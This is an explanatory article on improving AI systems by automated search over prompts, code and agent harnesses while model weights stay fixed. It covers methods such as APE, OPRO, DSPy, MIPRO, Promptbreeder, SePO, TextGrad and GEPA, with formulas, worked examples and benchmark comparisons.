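# Improving AI systems by automated search over prompts, code and agent designs while the model's weights stay fixed

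## What stays fixed, what is searched, and how the loop runs

Automated search over prompts, code and agent designs is a way to make an AI system better at a task without retraining the model inside it. A program changes the text or software around the model, runs the changed system on a set of test tasks, and keeps the change if the score goes up. It then starts again from the improved version. Some of these programs only reword a single instruction, while others rewrite all the software around the model. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) think that letting an AI coding agent redesign such software became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

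### The model and what surrounds it

A large language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units that pass numbers to one another through connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter, and the weights determine what text the model produces from a given input. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, training sets the weights by running the model through numerous examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and post-training then refines the model for particular uses with less computing. After that, the developer can leave the weights as they are, since answering questions does not change them. A model is called frozen if its weights do not change during the process under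 discussion.

Almost nobody uses a model on its own, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The software around the model matters even more for an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps. This software assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, runs whatever command the model replies with, adds the output to the next prompt, and eventually stops. It is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "harness" has no universally accepted definition, but its list of components is typical: prompts, tools, memory, rules for checking work, permissions, and the code that connects them.

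Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, turn this into notation. They write an agent at time *t* as a pair,

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the harness. An agent can then improve in two ways. Training produces a new θ and leaves Σ as it was. The methods here produce a new Σ, and θ at the next step equals θ at this one.

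Ren and colleagues distinguish the model and the harness from the execution state, which includes the conversation so far, half-finished plans and anything else in working memory. The execution state is easy to confuse with the harness because both can change while an agent runs, but it disappears when the task ends. A chatbot that picks up a user's name halfway through a conversation has changed only its execution state. If it writes the name into a memory file that it will consult next week, it has also changed the harness, Σ.

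The harness can matter a good deal. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran one fixed model, GPT-5.4-mini, in different harnesses on six benchmarks covering coding, web use and multi-step tasks. The model averaged 58.6% with each benchmark's reference agent, 64.8% in Codex (a coding agent that OpenAI's engineers built by hand), and 69.5% in harnesses found by automated search.

### Optimizing with slopes and without them

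Ordinary training works by gradients, and it begins with an error. The network processes an example, and a formula measures how far its output lies from the right one (for a language model, the error is large if the model gave the actual next word a low probability). Calculus then supplies the slope of that error with respect to each weight, which is to say how fast the error would rise if that one weight went up slightly. Geoffrey Hinton describes the step in terms of connections: each computes its own derivative of the overall error, and its strength then moves in the direction that makes the error smaller. In symbols,

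$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

with *E* for the error and η for a small step size. A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Every weight gets such a nudge, and then the next batch of examples comes in.

Gradient-based training does not work directly on the text of a prompt. There is no halfway point between the words "refund" and "invoice", so there is no gradient to follow from one to the other, and much the same is true of a line of code. A customer who rents a model over the internet also cannot compute gradients through the model, because the company does not release the weights. The customer can still try a prompt, record its score, and try another.

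Optimization of this kind has a large mathematical literature, much older than language models, under names such as derivative-free, black-box and zeroth-order optimization. In 1952, Enrico Fermi and Nicholas Metropolis used such a method to fit six unknown quantities to data, in one of the first calculations on MANIAC, an early computer (Larson, Menickelly and Wild, 2019, *Derivative-free optimization methods*). Evolutionary algorithms, which also belong to this class, keep a population of candidate solutions, make new ones by altering or combining the old, and drop those that score badly.

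Machine-learning engineers have long used the same idea to tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, such as the step size η. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) notes that trying each group of settings involves training a whole model. Every trial therefore changes weights, even though the outer search uses no gradients. A search over harnesses only has to run an existing model.

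Larson and colleagues warn in their survey of derivative-free methods that, compared with using gradients, choosing such a method usually means less accuracy, more computation or a smaller limit on problem size. It is unclear how far this warning applies to prompts and code, because the survey concentrates on problems with continuous variables and leaves out discrete ones, and text is discrete. The classical methods also choose their next candidate by geometry or chance, using only scores, whereas a language model can read the record of a failed attempt and write a change aimed at that failure.

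### The loop in symbols

Hong and colleagues give a formulation that fits nearly all of these methods. Let *m* be the fixed model and *h* a harness. Let *D* be a set of tasks, each consisting of a problem *x* and a right answer or success criterion *y*. Running the model in the harness on *x* gives an outcome, Agent(*m*, *h*, *x*), and a scoring function *r* compares this outcome with *y* and returns a number between 0 and 1. The score of a harness is its average over the tasks,

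$$s(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} r\big(\mathrm{Agent}(m,h,x),\,y\big),$$

and the aim is to find the harness with the highest score:

$$h^* \in \arg\max_{h} \; s(h).$$

The model *m* appears in the first line, but the second line maximizes over *h* only. *HGM-Dual* (2026) and Lee and colleagues state the same objective in different notation.

A search can't try every *h*, because that would mean trying every program that could surround the model. It returns the best harness among those it tried, and testing each one takes many rollouts (complete attempts at one task). Hong and colleagues allowed 15 candidate harnesses per benchmark. They ran each harness five times over a validation set of about 100 tasks, which comes to about 500 rollouts per harness, or roughly 8,000 for one search including the starting harness.

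Each version under test is called a candidate, and it can be as small as one sentence of instructions. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a candidate is a single Python file, and in those of Hong and colleagues it is a complete codebase. Larger candidates have a clear advantage because some improvements need several changes at once. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a new checking step may require the harness to store more information and to stop under a different condition. A search that changes one setting at a time could easily miss this improvement.

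The proposer writes the candidates. In most of these methods it is a language model, sometimes a stronger one than the model in the harness. Lee and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues used the same frozen model that does the tasks, so the agent has to repair its own harness. Proposers also differ enormously in how much information they receive. Lee and colleagues estimate that OPRO, an earlier prompt optimizer, works from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of past results per step. In their own most demanding setting, a single evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of traces, the text records of each rollout. No model can take that in at once, so their proposer looks through the files with ordinary search commands.

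The evaluator turns rollouts into scores. It may compare an answer with a known label, run a program's tests, or use another model as a judge. It must stay the same throughout the search so that scores are comparable. Zhang and colleagues keep both the model and the evaluator fixed and attribute any change in the results to the harness. That is slightly too strong, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so scores also vary a little by chance.

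Last comes the selection rule, which says which candidates survive and which one to modify next. The crudest rule keeps a candidate if it beats the current best and throws it away otherwise. Zhang and colleagues measure each edit on two sets of tasks and accept it only if neither score falls and at least one rises. (They call the second set "held-out" because the proposer never sees its traces. But its scores help decide which edits get in, so these are not held-out tasks in the strict sense of tasks that the loop never saw.)

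Many loops also keep an archive of earlier candidates. Hong and colleagues organise theirs as a family tree and choose the next parent at random from its five best harnesses, favouring high scores but giving some extra weight to harnesses with few offspring. Lee and colleagues let the proposer return to any earlier harness. Both systems finally evaluate the winner on a separate test set that the proposer has not seen.

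### Sorting support messages

In an invented example, a company wants a model to sort customer messages into "billing", "technical" and "other". It has 50 messages that its staff have already sorted, and a message scores 1 if the model's label matches theirs and 0 if not. The starting prompt, *h*₀, contains only an instruction to pick one of the three labels. With this prompt, the model labels 36 of the 50 messages correctly, an average score of 0.72.

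The proposer looks at the 14 mistakes. Two are fault reports that the model filed under "other", so the proposer writes *h*₁, which adds the rule that any message reporting a fault is technical. This fixes both mistakes, but five messages that *h*₀ had sorted correctly are now sorted wrongly. All five came from customers whose payment had failed, and the staff count such messages as billing. The score is (36 + 2 − 5)/50 = 0.66, so the loop rejects the candidate but keeps the record.

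Using that record, the proposer goes back to *h*₀ and finds eight more messages about failed payments among the ones *h*₀ got wrong. The next candidate, *h*₂, adds a different sentence: if the message concerns a charge or a refund, answer "billing", even if something is also broken. This corrects seven of the eight but makes two previously correct answers wrong.

| Prompt | Added to the starting prompt | Correct out of 50 | Score | Decision |
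|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₀ | nothing | 36 | 0.72 | starting point |
| *h*₁ | faults are always technical | 33 | 0.66 | reject |
| *h*₂ | charges and refunds are always billing | 41 | 0.82 | accept |

The search has used 150 rollouts and gained ten points, and the new system differs from the old one by only one sentence. Before relying on the new system, the company should run *h*₀ and *h*₂ on fresh messages, because *h*₂ was developed by studying these 50.

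DSPy's *Tutorial* describes a real run on nearly the same problem, using DSPy, a software library for building programs out of model calls. The small model GPT-4.1 nano had to judge the urgency, sentiment and subject of messages to a facilities company, and an optimizer named GEPA used GPT-5 to write new prompts for it. The run used 66 messages to learn from, 66 to compare candidates and 68 for the final test. GEPA first tries each new prompt on three messages and drops it unless it beats its parent on them. The first proposal, a page of careful rules about urgency, only matched its parent's score, so GEPA dropped it. By the end, the archive held 22 versions of the program, including the original, and the score on the 68 test messages had risen from 75.4% to 87.0%.

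The family tree from that run also shows why an archive is useful. The first new version added to the archive scored 71% on the comparison messages, slightly below the original's 72%, though it had presumably done better on its own three messages. A rule that kept only improvements on the full comparison set would have deleted it, but the eventual winner, which scored 86%, descended directly from it four generations later.

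This run left GPT-4.1 nano's weights unchanged, which is where the dispute over these methods starts. Many rules for AI define training as a change to the weights, so a search loop doesn't count as training under them, however much it improves the system. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, sets its limits by the number of computing operations used in training and post-training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the size of a training run probably won't remain a sufficient proxy for danger, and predicts that substantial danger will come from post-training or from the use of already trained models.

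## Searching for prompts by trial and score

The simplest prompt optimizers use only each candidate's score. GEPA, the optimizer in the support-message run, also uses written comments on each attempt, and Ren and colleagues put such methods in a separate class in their survey. Score-driven optimizers, which include most of the older ones, are easier to build because they need only some tasks with known answers and a model that can write prompts.

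### Sampling instructions and ranking them

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), has the shortest procedure. It shows a language model a few inputs and outputs, such as words and their plurals, and asks what instruction would turn the inputs into the outputs. It samples 50 answers, each of which is a candidate instruction. To limit the rollouts used on bad instructions, APE first scores each candidate on a small random subset of the training examples. It drops the low scorers, tests the rest on fresh examples, and repeats this until only a few remain. It then runs those on the whole training set and picks the one with the highest score.

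Zhou and colleagues tested APE on 24 small language tasks with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time. Leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the task scores, APE's instructions averaged 0.810 and instructions written by people averaged 0.749. They also tried a loop in which the model writes variants of the best instructions and APE scores those too. The pool improved overall, but the top instruction mostly stayed the same, and progress stopped after about three rounds. APE therefore samples and ranks instructions only once by default.

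Which prompt works best can depend on the model. Researchers had already found by hand that models reason better if their answer opens with "Let's think step by step". APE searched for a better opening and found a longer sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to 43.0%, from 40.7% with the original sentence. But *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that on Google's PaLM 2-L the longer sentence scored 58.8% and the original 71.8%.

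### Showing the model its earlier scores

Yang and colleagues proposed OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), which gives the proposer the results of earlier attempts. The proposer's input contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, then three sample problems and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. At each step, the proposer generates eight new instructions from this input. A second model, the scorer, tries each one on a fixed sample of about 260 GSM8K problems, and the results go into the list for the next step. A standard run has 200 steps.

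One run started from the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the sample. The proposer wrote "Let's break it down!" (71.3%) at step 4 and "Let's do the math!" (78.2%) at step 6. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", came at step 107 and scored 80.2% on both the sample and the separate test set.

Each step tests eight candidate prompts on 260 problems each, which adds up to roughly 12,500 answers by step 6. The score rose almost 18 points over those steps. The next two points took about 210,000 more answers, and a full run needs over 400,000 in total.

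Showing the model a list of past scores seems to help. OPRO did worse when Yang and colleagues hid the scores and kept only the order of the instructions. When they asked for 50 instructions at once, without a loop, the best was still the starting sentence, whereas OPRO had reached "Let's do the math!" after about the same number of candidates. Looping hardly helped APE, but APE's loop only asked for rewordings of a good instruction and never showed the model which earlier attempts had scored well or badly.

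The gain depended a lot on the scorer. The raw version of PaLM 2-L used here scored only 34.0% with no instruction, so it had a lot of room to improve. On text-bison, a Google model already trained to follow instructions, the best OPRO prompt reached 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for APE's sentence.

Small changes of wording can also have large, unexpected effects, so an optimizer that relies on similar prompts getting similar scores will often be wrong. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines the two, scored 49.4%.

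Yang and colleagues also used OPRO to find the shortest route through a set of cities, a task with no prompt wording to tune. GPT-4 solved all five 10-city problems but none of the five 50-city problems, where its routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest route, compared with 220% for text-bison. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) attributes such failures to the model, which may fail to identify the problem's structure or make mistakes in carrying out the steps. OPRO probably works better on prompts because a language model can already recognize a good instruction fairly well.

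### Compiling a chain of model calls

APE and OPRO tune one instruction for one model call. Many systems chain several calls, such as one that writes a search query and another that reads the results and answers. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, treat such a chain as a program. The programmer declares only the inputs and outputs of each call, as in "question -> answer", and connects the calls with ordinary Python code. The programmer also supplies a few training inputs and a metric, and an optimizer uses these to produce the prompts. Khattab and colleagues call this step compiling, by analogy with turning source code into machine code.

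DSPy's optimizer fills in an instruction and a few demonstrations for each call. The demonstrations are worked examples of the call's input and output, and they mattered more than the instructions in the DSPy experiments. DSPy can either paste the demonstrations into the prompt of a frozen model or train a small model on them, without changing the programmer's code.

Khattab and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's score rose from 33% to 82% on maths problems, and from 32% to 46% on questions that need several Wikipedia articles. The optimizer produced only part of these gains, because the figures compare a simple program with ones that a programmer had also improved, for example by adding a reasoning step.

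Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, built MIPRO, an optimizer for such programs. The DSPy library now contains a later version, MIPROv2, with the same three steps:

1. **Bootstrap demonstrations.** Run the program on training inputs. Whenever the final answer scores well, save the input and output of every call in that rollout as a demonstration. Nobody has to label the intermediate steps. Group the saved demonstrations into several alternative sets for each call.
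2. **Propose instructions.** Give a proposer model a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, some demonstrations and a tip such as "Keep the instruction clear and concise." Have it write several alternative instructions for each call.
3. **Search the combinations.** Choose one instruction and one demonstration set for each call, run the program on a small random batch, and record the score. Repeat. At intervals, run the combination with the best average on the full training set, and at the end return the one with the best full score.

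The third step can't try every combination. In one test, the program had two prompts, each with 30 instructions and 30 demonstration sets to choose from, which makes 30⁴, or 810,000, combinations. MIPRO therefore uses a Bayesian surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and estimates how well an untried combination would do without running the real test. It is Bayesian in that it starts with no preference among the options and revises its estimates after every score.

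The particular surrogate in MIPRO, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts the combinations tried so far into good and bad ones. It then favours options for which this ratio is high:

$$\frac{p(\text{option}\mid\text{good score})}{p(\text{option}\mid\text{bad score})}$$

Suppose instruction 7 appears in 40% of the good combinations and 5% of the bad ones. The ratio of the two is 8, so the search will pick that instruction more often. MIPRO's version also accounts for which options do well together.

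Opsahl-Ong and colleagues allowed the equivalent of 50 passes through 500 training examples for the two-prompt program, spread over about 300 small batches. That is 25,000 runs of the program, or 75,000 model calls at three per run. They could run this many because the model was Llama-3-8B, which is small enough for a single graphics processor. The table gives average test scores on four of their seven tasks for the best method of each type.

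| Task | Not optimized | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing two Wikipedia articles | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| The same, with odd formatting rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding evidence for a claim | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Predicting heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations accounted for most of the improvement, except where the task had rules that a handful of examples can't convey. For example, one formatting rule required an answer to end with "Peace!" if and only if it was a date. On heart disease, searching for instructions didn't improve performance. The starting instruction contained no medical criteria, and the optimizers couldn't infer any. MIPRO had the highest average on five of the seven tasks, though its lead in the first row of the table is too small to be meaningful.

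Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate in this design can only choose among the instructions from step 2, so what it learns does not help write better ones. OPRO does write new instructions during the search, but in a chain of calls it has trouble identifying which call is responsible for a good score. The version that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues adapted for chains gives every instruction the score of the whole program. GEPA, which its developers later compared with MIPROv2, avoids both problems by reading the traces.

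### Optimizing the optimizer's own prompt

In all these methods, a person writes the request that goes to the proposer, and that text never changes. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) applies selection to this text too. It keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit holds two task prompts, which the model applies in turn to a question, and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts. One starting mutation prompt is an instruction to write a version "as if you were explaining it to a child". Some units also include worked solutions as examples.

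To create the first population, Promptbreeder takes a short description of the problem, attaches a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style" (such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?"), and has the model write task prompts from the mixture. After that, evolution runs by binary tournament:

1. Draw two units at random.
2. Score each one on 100 random training questions.
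3. Copy the winner, mutate the copy, and overwrite the loser with it.

In the basic mutation, the model receives the mutation prompt *M* followed by the task prompt *P* and writes a new task prompt:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$$

Promptbreeder can also change the mutation prompt, using a further instruction *H*, the hyper-mutation prompt:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

It immediately applies the new *M′* to the unit's task prompt. If the resulting prompt wins tournaments, *M′* survives too, so selection acts on ways of rewriting prompts as well as on the prompts themselves.

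Promptbreeder picks one of nine mutation operators at random for each mutation. Some ignore the parent and have the model write a new prompt from the problem description. Others show the model a list of current prompts and ask it to continue the list. Fernando and colleagues first tried including scores in the list, as OPRO does, but the model failed to use the scores and copied entries instead. So in one operator they sorted the list from worst to best and told the model that it ran from best to worst, which produced more varied prompts. Another operator shows the model correct solutions and asks it to infer the instruction behind them.

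On GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9%, against 80.2% for OPRO. Its winning prompt was the single word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. For another set of arithmetic problems, the second of its two evolved prompts was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." On a test of recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line prompt written by hand. A Promptbreeder run took 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations, or 100,000 to 200,000 questions with two model calls each.

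Promptbreeder's lead over OPRO doesn't mean much, because Fernando and colleagues took OPRO's figure from its release, and the two teams got very different scores even for the same prompt. APE's "work this out" sentence scored 77.9% on PaLM 2-L in the Promptbreeder tests and 58.8% in the OPRO tests. The teams presumably set up the questions differently.

Evidence that evolving the mutation prompts helped is mixed too. On GSM8K, the two hyper-mutation operators produced an improved prompt 42% and 23% of the time, compared with 12% for direct mutation. Removing any of the self-referential parts usually hurt performance, but the varied wording of the first population mattered most, and it doesn't involve evolving mutation prompts. The most successful mutation prompt in a GSM8K run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which differs by one letter from the hyper-mutation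 prompt the researchers had written themselves.

*H* stays fixed throughout, so Promptbreeder still has a hand-written layer at the top. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) removes this layer by using the same procedure to improve task prompts and the prompt of the proposer that writes them. In the first stage, the proposer rewrites its own prompt, and a new version counts as better if the task prompts it writes lead to higher accuracy on a pool of tasks. In the second stage, the proposer keeps its best prompt and optimizes prompts for one target task. Tao and colleagues call the stages "pre-training" and "fine-tuning", although neither changes any weights.

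Each stage keeps an archive and runs for only five generations of two candidates. A candidate enters the archive if it does about as well as its parent or better. The proposer also reads examples of failed and successful answers, whereas OPRO by default uses only scores and sample problems to guide its proposals.

SePO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 71.89%, with a hand-written prompt, to 76.38% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the proposer. The largest gain was on AIME'25, a set of competition maths problems, where accuracy rose from 57.55% to 64.22%. Accuracy on Sudoku puzzles rose from 96.95% to 99.90%, although the first stage had not used them. With a different pair of models, the average gain was 2.13 points instead of 4.49.

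Self-reference accounts for only 1.44 points of that 4.49-point gain. When Tao and colleagues skipped the first stage, which evolves the proposer's prompt, and kept the hand-written one, the average was still 74.94%. Evolving the proposer's prompt on the target task alone gave an average of 74.09%, which is lower than with no first stage. The archive made a bigger difference, as the average fell to 72.64% when the search always edited its latest prompt instead.

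The first stage had a one-time cost of $37.14, and each target task then cost between $2.41 and $15.51. The 1.44-point gain may well be worth that cost, but it is a modest return for closing the loop.

### What a single score leaves out

A score provides little information for the computation needed to produce it. OPRO's scorer attempts about 260 problems to test one instruction, but the proposer receives only a whole number from 0 to 100, which is less information than the answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The proposer doesn't use the worked solutions, which show where the model misread a question or made an arithmetic error. The scores show that one instruction did better than another but not why, so the proposer needs many attempts to find a change that helps.

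Testing each prompt on fewer problems takes less compute but makes the score less reliable. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically shifts the score by about four percentage points, more than most single rewordings improve it.

One Promptbreeder experiment suggests how useful the discarded text is. Fernando and colleagues replaced the description of the hate-speech task with "Solve the Problem", so the model had to infer the task. The full system still reached 81.6%, compared with only 64.6% without the operator that works backwards from correct solutions.

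Failures were harder to use than successes. Yang and colleagues tried choosing OPRO's sample problems from those the model had got wrong with earlier instructions, but the results were about the same as with random problems. They concluded that the proposer couldn't work out from these problems alone what had caused the mistakes.

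## Rewriting prompts from written feedback, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

When Yang and colleagues gave OPRO's proposer problems that the model had got wrong, they left out the model's working. A trace includes this working, along with any tool calls and error messages, and these often show why an attempt failed.

Code shows the difference well. If a program doesn't compile, its score is 0 whether the model forgot a header file or called a function that doesn't exist. The compiler's error message distinguishes the two and usually gives the line number. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, point out that many evaluators produce text like this and then reduce it to a number. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o had to write code for an AMD chip, and on average its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. GEPA's final prompt warned against particular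 functions that the chip's library might not support, among other things, and average use rose to 26.85%. (GEPA developed the prompt on the same tasks, so this result says little about new ones.)

Traces are also useful when a program chains several model calls. If a program searches Wikipedia twice and then answers wrongly, its trace shows whether the second search missed the right article or the last call misread it. This identifies which prompt to change.

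### Textual gradients

*TextGrad* (2024) models its written feedback on backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards from a neural network's error to calculate how changing each weight would affect it. It treats each prompt, question and answer in a system as a node in a graph. Starting from a criticism of the final output, it works back through the graph, asking a language model how each earlier text should change to address the criticism of the later one. A model then rewrites the prompt using these comments.

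*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into three requests. In the support-message example, suppose a customer's app crashed and then charged them twice, and the model answers "technical".

1. Ask how the answer should change. It should be "billing", because the customer wants a refund.
2. Ask how the prompt should change to produce that answer. It should cover messages that mention both a fault and a charge.
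3. Ask for a new prompt that follows this advice.

The second request is meant to correspond to the chain rule of calculus. With θ for the prompt, *ŷ* for the answer and *L* for its evaluation, the analogy is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}.$$

A textual gradient is written criticism, not a derivative. A small enough step against a true gradient will reduce the error, but revising a prompt in response to a comment may not, and step size has no real counterpart in text. Ordinary training averages the gradients from several examples, whereas the version of textual gradients that Melcer and colleagues tested puts the comments one after another.

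They tested whether the comments behave like gradients. In some runs they gave the optimizer wrong answers as if they were correct, which should lower accuracy if the comments do behave that way. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of three sets of science, logic and arithmetic questions. Leaving out the answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. They also replaced the three requests with one that asked directly for a better prompt. This did significantly worse only on the logic puzzles, and only when the optimizer accepted every new prompt without testing it.

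These tests could miss small effects. With 30 runs per setting, the main tests had about a 79% chance of detecting a large drop. Melcer and colleagues think the new prompts mostly gave general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers within the length limit. A wrong answer key would do little damage to advice like that. Written feedback can therefore improve a prompt even if the proposer hasn't understood any particular mistake.

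### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) uses written feedback inside an evolutionary search. Agrawal and colleagues designed it for programs with one or more modules, each of which is a model call with its own prompt. It needs a feedback set of examples to learn from and a validation set for comparing candidates. GEPA first runs the starting program on the whole validation set and puts it in the archive. It then repeats these steps:

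1. Pick a parent from the archive, using the Pareto rule described below.
2. Pick one module, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on three examples from the feedback set. Save the traces, the scores and any written comments from the evaluator.
4. Show a language model the module's current prompt, together with its inputs, outputs and feedback on those examples. Have it work out what went right or wrong and write a new prompt.
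5. Run the changed program on the same three examples, and drop it unless its average score beats the parent's.
6. Run a survivor on the whole validation set, record its score on every example, and add it to the archive.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the program with the highest average on the validation set. A rejected candidate takes about six rollouts, while an accepted one takes 306 if the validation set has 300 examples. GEPA therefore uses most of its rollouts to compare candidates and only a small share to produce the traces that the proposer uses to revise prompts.

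In step 4, GEPA instructs the model to include any "niche and domain specific factual information" it finds, so the prompts become long and specific. For example, one module had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its starting prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version states that the first search often covers just one of the things in the question, and that the second query should look for whatever is missing. In the prompt's example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the second query should search for the region.

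A single rewrite can account for most of the gain. On a task about protecting private information, the starting prompt scored 82.3 on the validation set and an early rewrite scored 91.0. Later versions added more rules about names, dates and places, and two of them reached 94.4 and 94.7.

### Choosing parents from the Pareto frontier

If a search always picks the program with the highest average score as the parent, it can use its whole budget trying to improve one good prompt while a prompt with a lower average but a useful idea goes unused in the archive.

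GEPA instead compares candidates by their scores on individual tasks. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is normally the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. GEPA uses a narrower set, in which each candidate must also have the best score, or tie for it, on at least one task.

In this invented example, three prompts have each attempted four tasks:

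| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.45 |

The best scores are in bold. B ties for the best score on task 2, but A dominates it, so GEPA removes B. That leaves A with the best score on three tasks and C with the best on one. GEPA then picks a parent at random in proportion to these counts:

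$$P(A) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad P(C) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

C has the lowest average, but GEPA will choose it as the parent a quarter of the time because what its prompt contains about task 4 may be worth keeping. Under this rule, a prompt that comes a close second on every task can never be a parent, even if it has the highest average. GEPA can still return that prompt at the end of the search.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the Pareto rule with Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. The starting programs had an average score of 48.9 across four tasks. GEPA reached 54.9 when it always chose the candidate with the best average score as the parent, and 61.3 when it used the Pareto rule, so the Pareto rule accounted for about half of the total gain.

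GEPA also has an optional merge step. Suppose two programs descend from the same ancestor, and one has a better prompt for writing queries while the other has a better prompt for summarising documents. Merging puts both prompts into a single program. If the same prompt has changed in both programs, GEPA uses the version from the higher-scoring one. It merges two programs only if neither scores below their common ancestor.

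This merging step raised the four-task average from 67.0 to 68.7 with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 61.3 to 57.6 with Qwen3-8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspected they had merged at the wrong time for Qwen. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*. They tried nine combinations of timing and merge method on five datasets and found that merging could help both models if configured well. But they could not predict from the text of two prompts whether a merge would succeed, and their method for avoiding bad merges didn't consistently beat not merging.

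### GEPA against GRPO

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common version for language models. It runs the model several times on the same task and compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

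If 3 of 12 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, GRPO gives each success a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all 12 fail, every reward equals the mean, so GRPO gets no training signal, whereas GEPA can still use the text of the 12 traces.

In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare the methods on six tasks. HotpotQA's questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding the evidence for a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact rules about its output. PUPA requires getting help from an outside model without giving it private information. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of maths problems.

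GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task. MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations, used between 2,270 and 6,926 on the four language tasks, and GEPA had roughly the same budget on each. The table gives Qwen3-8B's test scores on those four tasks. Its last column shows how many rollouts GEPA had used when it found its best program.

| Task | Start | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
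|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,438 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 678 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 6,858 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,157 |

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, reports that GEPA leads GRPO by an average of 10 points on these four tasks. The ICLR version adds the maths tasks and reports an average lead of 6 points over six tasks, with a maximum of 19. GRPO won on AIME-2025, and the fall in the average from 10 to 6 implies that it beat GEPA by a total of about five points across the two maths tasks.

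GEPA also beat MIPROv2 on all four language tasks with both models. Its average lead was about 6 points with Qwen3-8B and 7 with GPT-4.1 mini. The ICLR abstract gives the lead as more than 10 points, including 12 on AIME-2025, but that figure describes its better results.

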